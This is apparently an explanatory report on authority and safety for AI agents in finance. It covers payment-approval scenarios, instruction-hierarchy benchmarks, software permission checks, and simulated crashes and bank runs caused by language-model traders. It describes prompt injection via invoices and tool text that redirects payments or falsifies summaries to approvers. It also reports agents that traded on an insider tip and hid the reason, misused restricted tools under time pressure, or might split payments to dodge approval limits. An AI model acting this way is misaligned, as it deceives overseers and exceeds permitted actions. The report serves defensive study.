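Suppose the company requires two finance staff to approve any payment above $40,000. At 3 p.m. the finance director, one of the approvers, tells the agent to pay Harlow's $48,000 invoice today. The bank's cut-off is 4 p.m., and the invoice includes a notice that Harlow has changed banks.

| Source | What it may change | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|
| Payment policy | The thresholds and the number of approvals | Whether the company owes Harlow money |
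| Director's message | The invoice's place in the queue, and one of the two approvals | The need for a second approval, or Harlow's account number |
| Invoice | What Harlow claims about the amount, due date and account | The account that the agent pays |
| Supplier file | The account that the agent pays, once staff have confirmed it | The number of approvals |
| Second approver | The remaining approval | The policy |

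The agent should move the invoice to the front of the queue. With only an hour left, it should request the second approval and, at the same time, ask a clerk to call Harlow on a number the company already has. The director's message counts as an approval only if she sent it through the approval system, because a fraudster can put her name on an email.

If both answers arrive by 4 p.m., the agent pays the confirmed account. Otherwise it holds the payment and tells the director what is missing. It shouldn't send the money to the old account just to meet the deadline, because Harlow may have closed that account. The director may be able to change the two-approval rule, but only through the company's procedure for policy changes.

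*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A trusted directory may identify a recipient whom the agent already has permission to contact. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in someone else, following it would require wider permission. Both texts are relevant to the task, so relevance doesn't establish authority.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes four questions for every step: who issued the command, whether the task is authorized, whether this action serves the task, and whether information stays within permitted bounds. Paying Harlow passes the first two, because the director may request the payment and the company owes the money. Sending the money to the new account fails the fourth, because the agent would copy an unconfirmed account number from an invoice into a payment order. An agent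 that checked only the director's identity would miss that problem.

### The ranking that developers train into models

In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest form of this ranking, in which the developer's instructions in the system message outrank the user's requests, and those outrank any text that a tool returns.

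OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. The next levels, in order, are OpenAI's system rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that the context can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

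When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the agent should follow the later one. It should not follow a lower-level instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level one. Under this second rule, the agent shouldn't split the $48,000 payment to avoid the approval threshold.

In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model (Fortune, 2026). *Claude’s Constitution* names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, operators (the companies that build on the model) and users. It usually gives Anthropic the most weight and users the least, but states, "This is not a strict hierarchy". For example, operators cannot remove certain protections for users, and Claude may refuse a request from Anthropic that it considers unethical. Claude should treat commands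 in emails, documents and tool results as information rather than instructions, and do the same with replies from other agents that it directs.

Both rankings give the right answer on the Harlow invoice if the payment policy is in the company's standing instructions. The policy then outranks the director's message, and the invoice has no authority.

However, these hierarchies mostly rank the channels through which instructions arrive rather than the people who send them. If the director and a clerk both write to the agent as users, they have the same rank, so under OpenAI's rule a later message from the clerk would supersede the director's order. The company can add its own rules about who decides what, but the model also needs reliable information about who is writing.

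The company's own software assigns the channel labels and can get them wrong. OpenAI explains that the application sets the role of each message and that the user role is also a catch-all for data. If the software pastes an invoice into a user message without marking it as quoted text, the supplier's sentence about new bank details has a user's authority, and a model that follows the ranking perfectly could still obey it.

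Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it favours rules where mistakes would do so much harm that predictability becomes critical, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Payments meet both conditions. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents.

### How well models keep to the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 instruction conflicts, running each conflict five times. In some conflicts, a user asked for something that the system instructions prohibited. In others, a tool result contained an instruction that went against the user's task.

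The models followed the higher-ranking instruction in an average of 84.6% of conflicts with a user and 69.6% of conflicts with tool text. They succeeded more than 96% of the time when there was no conflict, so the conflict itself caused most failures. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and the average also varied with what the higher-ranking instruction protected.

| What the instruction protects | Kept when a user pushes against it | Kept when tool text pushes against it |
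|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and format of the answer | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness of the answer | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the agent may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| The target and details of a tool call | 91.5% | 76.7% |

The Harlow invoice most resembles the last row, because text from outside the company is meant to redirect a permitted action. Resistance to such tool text varied widely by model, from 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 99.3% for GPT 5.4 to 30.9% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 8.5% for Qwen 3 235B.

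A model that resists instructions in tool text may still break its limits when a user asks it to. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% against tool text in every category, but when users asked it to break limits on which tools it could use, it kept to them only 81.6% of the time. Across all models, compliance was lowest for instructions to use no tools at all, at 53.2%. A company that makes its agent read-only with a sentence in the prompt is relying on this kind of instruction.

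Injected text can do harm without causing a payment. When text from a tool contained instructions to misreport what a source said, models resisted only 45.4% of the time. Text injected into an invoice could lead the agent to tell an approver falsely that the account number matches the one on file. This is another reason not to let approvers rely on the agent's summary.

A detailed warning about instructions in tool results raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied by model. Compliance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20 and stayed at about 5% for Qwen 3 235B.

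These results probably don't transfer exactly to a bank. The simulated agents worked in programming, retail and health support, and newer models have since replaced GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The test also used fixed templates, whereas a fraudster can keep rewriting an invoice until it works. A model could often pass by refusing, so a high score doesn't mean it completed the user's task.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found large differences between models even in simple conflicts over formatting and style. Of the eight models tested, some tended to follow the system instruction, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, although its internal activity already indicated which instruction it would follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with system instructions from 13.2%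 to 53.0%. This was tested on only four conflicts, and it is unclear whether it would work for a safety rule.

### Goals that press against rules

An agent can also break a rule because the rule gets in the way of its task. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated company under pressure to improve its results. The agent received an inside tip about a merger. Although management disapproved of insider trading, the agent often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. This was one invented scenario with a model that is now old, but the goal and the rule both came from the agent's own company, and no outsider had tried to steer it.

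PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows* describes PropensityBench, which Scale AI and academic researchers later used to measure the effect of pressure more broadly. Agents had to solve problems in several steps and could choose between permitted and restricted tools. Under low pressure, they misused restricted tools in an average of 18.6% of cases. When the researchers cut the time or number of steps available, the rate rose to 46.9%. One model went from just over 2% to more than 40%, so testing it only under low pressure would have made it look much safer than it was.

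The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and attempts by an agent to copy itself. None involved finance, so the percentages don't predict how often a payment agent would bypass an approval. But time is routinely short in finance. The Harlow payment, for example, has to go out within an hour.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, though it had become better at completing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it work around obstacles. A missing approval and a temporary network error can both block a payment agent, but the agent should try to get past only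 the network error.

The company can reduce the pressure by telling the agent that holding a payment is acceptable and giving it someone to notify. The company should still assume that the agent may look for a way around the limit. Software can block the two $24,000 payments by adding up all payments for an invoice before applying the approval threshold.

### Checking authority in software

In *Context Is Not Authority*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that software should check an agent's authority each time the agent acts, because information can be correct and relevant without giving permission for anything. They describe six ways in which financial agents confuse information with permission.

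| Failure pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal hardening | "Momentum is strong" becomes "buy now" |
| Evidence staleness | An agent promises a fee from a schedule that has since changed |
| Coverage debt hiding | Confident wording about past performance covers up a missing estimate of trading costs |
| Receipt misuse | A record that reserves money for a trade passes for permission to trade |
| Dialogue-to-policy deployment | "Relax drawdown checks after hours" becomes a live rule, though nobody has said how to measure the drawdown (a fall from a previous peak) |
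| Authority drift across turns | An agent repeats a recommendation to buy after news has changed the situation |

Their system, SAGE-Fin, sits between the agent and whatever carries out its decisions. It first converts the agent's proposal into a structured request that states the type of action, its scope and the evidence it requires. Missing or outdated evidence counts as "coverage debt". A controller then calculates the most that the agent may do:

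A = A_base ∧ A_coverage ∧ A_state ∧ A_regime

Here A_base is the limit for that type of request. The other terms are limits based on the evidence, the current state of the account and system, and market conditions. The symbol ∧ selects the most restrictive limit. For trades, the levels from most to least restrictive are blocked, diagnosis, education, simulated trading and a small live trade. If the type of request allows a small live trade but the missing cost estimate allows only simulated trading, the agent may make only a simulated trade, however strong its case for buying.

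If the request is within the limit, SAGE-Fin issues a receipt, a record of permission for one exact action. The receipt states the issuer, account, scope and expiry time. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the action's details that changes if anyone alters them. Just before the action, the software checks the receipt again against current conditions. A receipt for reserving money cannot authorise a trade, because the trading software accepts only receipts issued for trades.

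In the Harlow case, the company could tie both approvals to an order to pay $48,000 to a particular account, so the agent couldn't use the director's approval for a different order. If somebody changed the account after she approved the payment, the hash would no longer match and she would have to approve it again.

*AIRGuard* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents in general. Its software records who granted a permission, to whom, for which targets and for how long. It rejects any permission whose supposed issuer comes from a web page or tool result. The permission for a single step cannot be wider than the permission for the whole task.

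Tang and colleagues tested their rules on 616 cases they wrote themselves, 587 of which the full system should reject. They compared the full system with four simpler sets of rules.

| Rules | Cases approved out of the 587 |
|---|---|
| Instructions in ordinary language | 296 |
| Fixed checklist | 294 |
| Check for prohibited wording and missing evidence | 296 |
| Receipts checked only when issued | 61 |
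| Full system | 0 |

The full system's own rules determined which cases it should reject, so the zero doesn't show that it is perfectly safe. No language model took part, so the 296 approvals in the first row don't show how often a real agent would ignore its instructions. The comparison does show which cases each check is designed to catch. In the 61 cases, for example, the receipt was acceptable when the system issued it but no longer authorised the action by the time it was used. A separate prototype made the same decision as the reference version in all 616 cases, which Tang and colleagues describe as evidence that the software follows their rules, not that the rules are right.

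The part of SAGE-Fin that checks replies to customers ran live at an unnamed digital-asset platform, where a separate operations team gave it a strongly positive review. The platform did not allow performance figures to be published. The parts that control trades and risk policies have run only as prototypes.

Tang and colleagues also describe three earlier failures at the platform. In one, an agent quoted a fee without current information about the customer's fee tier, which could commit the platform to a wrong price. In another, an agent repeated a correct answer about identity checks when the customer asked again later in the conversation, which seems more like poor service than an unauthorised act.

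The design protects only actions that pass through it, so a payment agent with a second route to the bank could avoid every check. It also depends on correct data and on accurately converting ordinary language into a structured request. The prototype doesn't record which receipts the agent has already used, so one valid receipt could authorise the same payment twice. An idempotency key would prevent this. The design also doesn't guarantee that a legitimate payment will go through. If an evidence source stays unavailable, the system may block every payment that depends on it. Tang and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

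### Where training is enough

Training is probably enough when a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it before it matters. If the director wants a report in two pages and the standing instructions call for five, the agent can follow the ranking, and a wrong choice wastes a few minutes. Writing software for every such conflict would take more work than correcting the errors.

Payments are different, even with a model that follows the ranking very well. Suppose fraudsters send the company 20 invoices with false bank details each month, or 240 a year. If the agent resisted 99.3% of them, as GPT 5.4 did in the closest category of IH-Benchmark, it would pay one or two a year. At $18,400 each, the expected annual loss would be about $31,000. At the average model's rate of 76.7%, it would pay about 56 a year. The account-number check described earlier would stop all 240, as long as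 the invoices can't change the supplier file.

The company should therefore use software to enforce any limit it can state as a fact, such as an amount, an account, a permitted tool or a required approval. Agents also face the most pressure to break these limits, because doing so can be the quickest way to finish a task. Software enforces pre-trade limits in the same way. Training is still useful as an extra safeguard, because an agent that recognises a suspicious invoice can alert staff instead of repeatedly submitting an order that the software will reject.

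Orders to hold a payment should require less authority than orders to release one. If a clerk doubts the Harlow invoice, the company can let her pause it even though the director wants it paid, because a day's delay usually costs less than sending $48,000 to the wrong account. But a stop order must come from an authorised source. In IH-Benchmark, text from tools that tried to suppress a required action succeeded in more than a third of cases. A fraudster could use an invoice to stop the agent from alerting staff, or a disgruntled supplier could try to block payments to a competitor. Payments that can't safely wait, such as payroll, may need a stricter rule.

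Software can't settle a conflict if the company hasn't decided who has authority or what the instruction means. A pre-trade check can stop the portfolio agent from buying the forbidden share in its index, but the client or portfolio manager has to choose whether to hold cash, buy a similar share or spread the money across the rest of the index. The agent can work out the cost of each option for them.

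## Whether individually safe responses make a safe market

A trading firm can cap its agent's losses and have software stop the agent when the data look wrong. These rules protect the firm, but they can harm everyone else if many firms apply them at once. Each sale forced by a loss cap lowers the price that other firms see, and each agent that stops trading leaves them with fewer buyers.

### How protective rules combine

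Suppose ten firms hold the same stock, which trades just above $99. Each has set its software to sell when the price falls to a chosen level: $99.00 for one firm, $98.60 for the next, then $98.20 and so on. If each firm's sale lowers the price by 30 cents, a dip to $99.00 causes one sale and the price settles at $98.70. If each sale lowers the price by 50 cents, the first sale lowers it to $98.50, which is below the next firm's level. All ten firms then sell, and the price ends at $94. The firms' rules are the same in both cases, and no firm can tell from its own records which case it is in.

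If the firms' software stopped trading at those levels and kept the shares, the price would stay at $99. But stopping can do damage too, especially when the firms that stop are market makers, which earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 10,000 shares, and their systems pause when a price looks wrong. If one pauses, an investor selling 50,000 shares can still sell them all to the other nine. If nine pause, the investor can sell only 10,000 at the current price and has to sell the rest for whatever anyone else will pay. The resulting prices look even stranger, which gives the market makers more reason to stay out.

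### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Something like this happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. The main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. This account comes from the executive summary of *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

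At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The firm could instead have sold the contracts as one block or had a person manage the sale, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

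A 9% rule speeds up selling whenever trading gets busier, even though it looks cautious because it keeps the seller to a small share of the market. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next, and if volume jumps to 100,000, it sells 9,000. On 6 May much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They bought some of the contracts, then began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised volume without adding real buyers, so the program sold faster.

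Meanwhile, many firms that usually stood ready to trade with buyers and sellers withdrew. Their automated systems paused when prices moved beyond preset thresholds, so staff could check whether the data were right and whether the firm was taking too much risk. Some firms then traded less or stopped trading. These precautions were sensible for each firm and similar to those recommended for AI agents.

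At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices steadied and then began to recover. Trading in individual shares had no such pause. As buyers of those shares disappeared, some orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares of large companies traded for as little as a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their level a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

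The pause came just before the recovery, which suggests that it helped, although prices might have recovered anyway. The episode also shows the limits of pausing a single market, since shares kept falling after futures had steadied.

Some dispute that the sell program caused the crash. CME, which runs the futures exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% while the program was running. But these low percentages are weak evidence that the program was harmless, because the traders who passed contracts back and forth had inflated the total volume. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. These disputes are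 mainly about what started the fall, and the withdrawal of buyers would matter for AI agents whichever explanation is right.

### A simulated market of language-model traders

Wang and Saxena, whose audit found no hard limits in published trading agents' code, also tested what could happen when many such agents trade the same share. They first measured how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model started with 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold in response to 108 market descriptions, each presented three times. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

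DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they almost always sold the whole position. Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

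The tests also included hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2013, for example, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. When the message named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and recognised the hoax in most of the others. When the message said "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A firm that tests its agent on famous hoaxes may therefore be testing the agent's memory of them. Luna almost always held its shares after this message and usually said the report needed confirmation, so selling on bad news is not inevitable.

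Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for one share with a true value of $100, in which agents followed the choices they had measured. Each second, the price changes by

ΔP = λQ + ε

where Q is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, λ is the price change per share and ε is random noise. λ starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when prices swing, because fewer people are then willing to trade. Value traders push the price back towards $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below it.

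The price should therefore stop falling roughly where value traders buy as fast as others sell. If others sell F shares a second, that point is F/80 dollars below the true value.

| Who sells | Shares and time | Shares per second (F) | Estimated fall (F/80) | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate sell program | 120,000 in 10 minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| A larger program, to imitate 2010 | 220,000 in 5 minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
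| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | about 112,000 in 4 minutes | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The estimate works for the two programs but understates how far the agents push the price down. The agents sell fewer shares than the moderate program but cause almost four times the fall, partly because they all make a decision within the same four minutes. They also sell in blocks of 300, and when several blocks arrive together, the price swings, λ rises and the next block has a larger effect on the price.

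Wang and Saxena count a price fall to 5% below the true value as a flash crash. The fake headline caused one in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were similar. The price usually recovered within minutes, but by then the agents had sold most of their owners' shares at low prices. With 400 agents, the owners ended up about 5% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

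The agents could also worsen a fall they had not started. In the imitation of the 2010 crash, a sell program alone lowered the price by 9.2%. Adding 400 agents running DeepSeek, the model most inclined to sell on falling prices, deepened the fall to 17.3%. The same number of Gemini agents deepened it to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect.

### Pauses, halts and forced sales

After 2010, US exchanges introduced a trading pause called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, a share cannot trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If it stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The fake headline caused a crash in most of the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, but it never triggered the pause.

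The limit follows a moving average, so a gradual fall in price may not reach it. Suppose a price stays at $100 for a minute, then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes. Its five-minute average is (100 + 4 × 96)/5 = $96.80, and the lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96. The price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit. A sudden drop from a steady $100 to $92 would have reached it immediately, because the limit would still have been $95.

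Wang and Saxena compared this pause with two controls on the agents themselves. The first was the automatic halt described earlier, which here froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. The second combined a cap on each position with a limit that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The figures below are the average deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Moderate sell program | 2010-sized crash |
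|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss and position limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The loss limit was less effective against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The halt worked in all three cases and reduced the headline's effect to about 1%.

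A loss limit that sold the shares did far more harm than one that stopped the agent. With a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The automatic halt could not contain the larger crash because the forced sales bypassed it. The price equation shows how such a collapse can happen. If 400 agents together sell 120,000 shares almost at once, the price falls by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48 before value traders can respond, and by more if λ has risen.

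Such a collapse is unlikely in practice because real investors choose different limits and exchanges would block trades so far from recent prices. But the result agrees in direction with the ten-firm example above: when many agents hold the same share, stopping them is safer for the market than making them sell.

The halt also disrupts normal trading. In an hour with no shock, it stopped Gemini agents 2.4 times on average, and with both controls their trading fell by more than half. A less sensitive threshold reduced this to 1.5 halts an hour. To check whether a halt would trap investors when bad news was true, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents drove the price about 10% below the new value. With controls, the price ended close to it, so investors who could not sell in the rush were better off.

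### What the simulation assumes

These results depend on how many agents hold the share, when they trade and who is willing to buy. Wang and Saxena changed several of these assumptions for DeepSeek agents and counted how often the headline still caused a crash.

| Change to the simulation | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
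| Price impact stays constant | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents act for five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Decision cycles vary from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

The number of agents needed to cause a crash is therefore uncertain, but crashes still occur when there are enough of them. Even when the agents' decision cycles varied, 600 agents caused a crash in 97% of runs. Of these assumptions, timing matters most. Robinhood, for example, turns approvals on by default, so many sales would wait until customers looked at their phones. But agents that start work whenever a headline arrives could be more closely synchronised than those in the simulation.

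It is also unclear how many real accounts it would take to cause a crash. The simulated share is thinly traded, since selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, a crash required 1,500 agents, which Wang and Saxena compare to about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same share. If real accounts each held $3,000 of it, a crash would require 15,000 of them, or about 10% of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

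The value traders are also unrealistically dependable. They know what the share is worth and keep buying however far the price falls, whereas in 2010 many of the usual buyers left the market. When Wang and Saxena halved the number of value traders, the larger sell program with 400 DeepSeek agents lowered the price by 31.6% instead of 17.3%.

This also affects the case for automatic halts. In the simulation, the halted agents are mostly sellers, and the buyers keep trading. If the agents were market makers, the same halt would remove buyers, as the automatic pauses did in 2010. The results therefore support halts for agents that invest for customers, but they provide little evidence about halting agents that other traders rely on to buy.

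The simulation also does not show that language models are worse than the traders they replace. In 2000, before such models existed, a fake press release about Emulex, a technology company, wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

### Runs on banks and funds

A bank run shows the same problem more clearly, because the withdrawals themselves cause the damage. A bank keeps some of its deposits in cash and invests the rest. If too many depositors want their money at once, it has to sell investments at a loss, which can ruin an otherwise sound bank. So each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others do. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked for more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023.

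Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, put language models in this position. Fifteen agents with deposits in a simulated bank decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. They could not communicate, and they saw the bank's condition one round late. In another simulation, eight agents who had lent to a borrower chose whether to extend their loans or demand repayment. The bank and the borrower would both have survived if the agents had left their money in place. Fu and colleagues ran each simulation five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 77% of its runs and the borrower in 83%.

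Crowdfunding went better. A project needed pledges from 14 of 15 agents, and it failed to launch in only 23% of runs. Crowdfunding did better because hesitation caused no lasting damage. An agent that waited one round could still pledge in the next, whereas each withdrawal from the bank weakened it for the remaining depositors.

These failure rates shouldn't be applied to real banks, because Fu and colleagues set the finances so that the outcome depended on the agents' choices, and every agent in a run used the same model. Each agent also stated a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to draw its action at random. If 15 depositors each report only a 2% chance in each of 12 rounds, the chance that at least one withdraws is 1 − 0.98¹⁸⁰, or about 97%. So an agent that is very likely to stay can still help start a run. But such small probabilities can't explain most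 of the failures, because the average withdrawal rate was about 54%.

Fu and colleagues found that binding promises helped. They tried three arrangements: the bank paid depositors to promise to stay, asked them to promise without payment, or let them form their own coalition. The software enforced each promise, although agents in the two unpaid arrangements could leave after giving notice. Coalitions cut bank failures from 77% to 26%. Among the lenders, the unpaid agreement organised by the borrower gave the best overall results. Getting enough agents to promise early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals, mattered more than paying them.

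Language models did better in an earlier experiment, which Sophia Kazinnik describes in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025). She compared them with Q-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error, as investors in a mutual fund. Investors could redeem early for a smaller but certain payment, or stay for a larger one that shrank if others redeemed. The Q-learning agents often redeemed when the fund was healthy, while the language models stayed closer to the optimal choice in economic theory.

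Kazinnik explains that Q-learning agents learn the wrong lesson when staying sometimes pays nothing. A simple version of their learning rule shows how:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest payment − old estimate)

Here α determines how much one result changes an agent's estimate. Suppose redeeming always pays $1.00, while staying pays $1.50 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, or $1.35 on average. An agent with an α of 0.2 that values staying at $1.20 stays and happens to get nothing. Its estimate falls to $0.96, so it starts to redeem. Unless it tries staying again, it never learns that staying pays more on average. A bad day could lead thousands of such agents to make the same mistake.

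The language models disagreed with one another more, even in the same situation. Kazinnik regards this as a loss of predictability, but disagreement also makes a run less likely, because the investors don't all leave together. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, however, two of the three models sold every time they read the fake headline. Language models may well vary when a situation is ambiguous and agree when they read something alarming. If so, tests in calm conditions would overstate how diverse a group of agents would be in a crisis.

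### The case for a market-wide kill switch

The Bank of England is testing simulation methods with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out what makes AI agents herd, or act alike. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said this work could also explore remedies. One would be to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Another would be guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

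This is an idea to study rather than a plan. Breeden also said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, and that cyberattacks are her most immediate concern. But the Bank is under pressure to act. In January a parliamentary committee accused it and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, Computer Weekly reports. The Bank rejected that description in a letter published in April, citing its tests of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

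Stock markets already have halts that apply to all traders. All US exchanges stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, which happened four times in March 2020. A new kill switch would be most useful if it could stop faulty agents and let everyone else continue. The exchange would need to know which orders come from AI agents, but an order to sell 300 shares looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. EU firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but the algorithm's label doesn't necessarily identify the language model behind it. Two brokers could use differently labelled algorithms that rely on the same model.

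If the exchange can't separate the agents, it has to stop everyone, including buyers who could have ended the fall and firms halfway through a hedge. Investors may also sell sooner because they expect a halt. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, having closed the market early on two of those days. Its regulator acknowledged that the halts had drawn prices towards the threshold that triggered them. The authorities would also have to distinguish a faulty model from a correct reaction to bad news, probably within minutes.

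A broker can more easily act selectively, because it knows which accounts belong to agents. It could limit the combined rate at which those accounts sell any one stock. In the simulated market, if a broker released no more than 100 shares a second, the estimated fall would be 100/80, or $1.25. Selling 120,000 shares would then take 20 minutes. Customers at the back of the queue might object, and the limit would fail if agents at many other brokers were selling too. Coordinating those brokers is a job for a regulator or an exchange, and the need for this coordination is the best argument for some market-wide mechanism.

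### The Financial Stability Board's position

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has identified the same risk but places most of the responsibility on individual firms. Its draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), warns that firms that share AI models, data or infrastructure may behave alike and worsen a crisis, and that several agents may interact in unforeseen ways even if they don't collude. But its 12 recommended practices deal with how a firm governs, tests and supervises its own AI. They are voluntary, and the FSB says they do not set an international standard.

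The final version, published on 15 October, calls for closer human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also drops earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes its warning that an agent's behaviour can change when it receives new tools or prompts.

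Approval triggers could slow a wave of selling, because people take different amounts of time to respond. But if a 3% fall made every firm's agent wait for approval, agents that would have bought the share would wait too. A firm can't discover this problem by testing only its own agent. Regulators would have to compare many firms' triggers and ask the firms to choose different ones.

The industry emphasises what could be lost under strict controls. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, told the FSB that new forms of AI, including agents, could bring significant benefits. Some of those benefits could help in a crisis. An agent that buys during an unjustified fall, as Gemini sometimes did, makes the market more stable, and a blanket halt would stop that agent too.

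### What live markets could show

The main disagreement is about how alike real agents are and how much they trade. Simulations can't settle either question. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* uses decisions made by real models, but in an invented market. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), which examines whether AI wealth advisers would sell at the same time, uses real past returns but simulates the rest.

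Similarity matters because it stops individual errors from cancelling out. If N traders are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average decision is as variable as that of

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent traders. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones, which would correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.68. Even a low correlation matters in a large group. With a ρ of 0.1, Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts would amount to about ten independent traders. With a ρ of zero, they would be 150,000, and their mistakes would largely cancel out.

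To measure how similarly agents trade, regulators would need broker records showing each agent's orders, timed to the second, its holdings beforehand, the model it used and whether a person approved the trade. They could then compare the orders agents placed in the minutes after surprising news with those of ordinary customers and conventional algorithms. Correlation on an average day would be a poor guide, because agents may place similar orders mainly in response to alarming news.

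The records would also have to include how much the agents sell relative to how much others are ready to buy. A thousand identical agents that each hold a few hundred dollars of a share are harmless if billions of dollars of it trade each day. In a small company's shares, the same agents could be most of the sellers.

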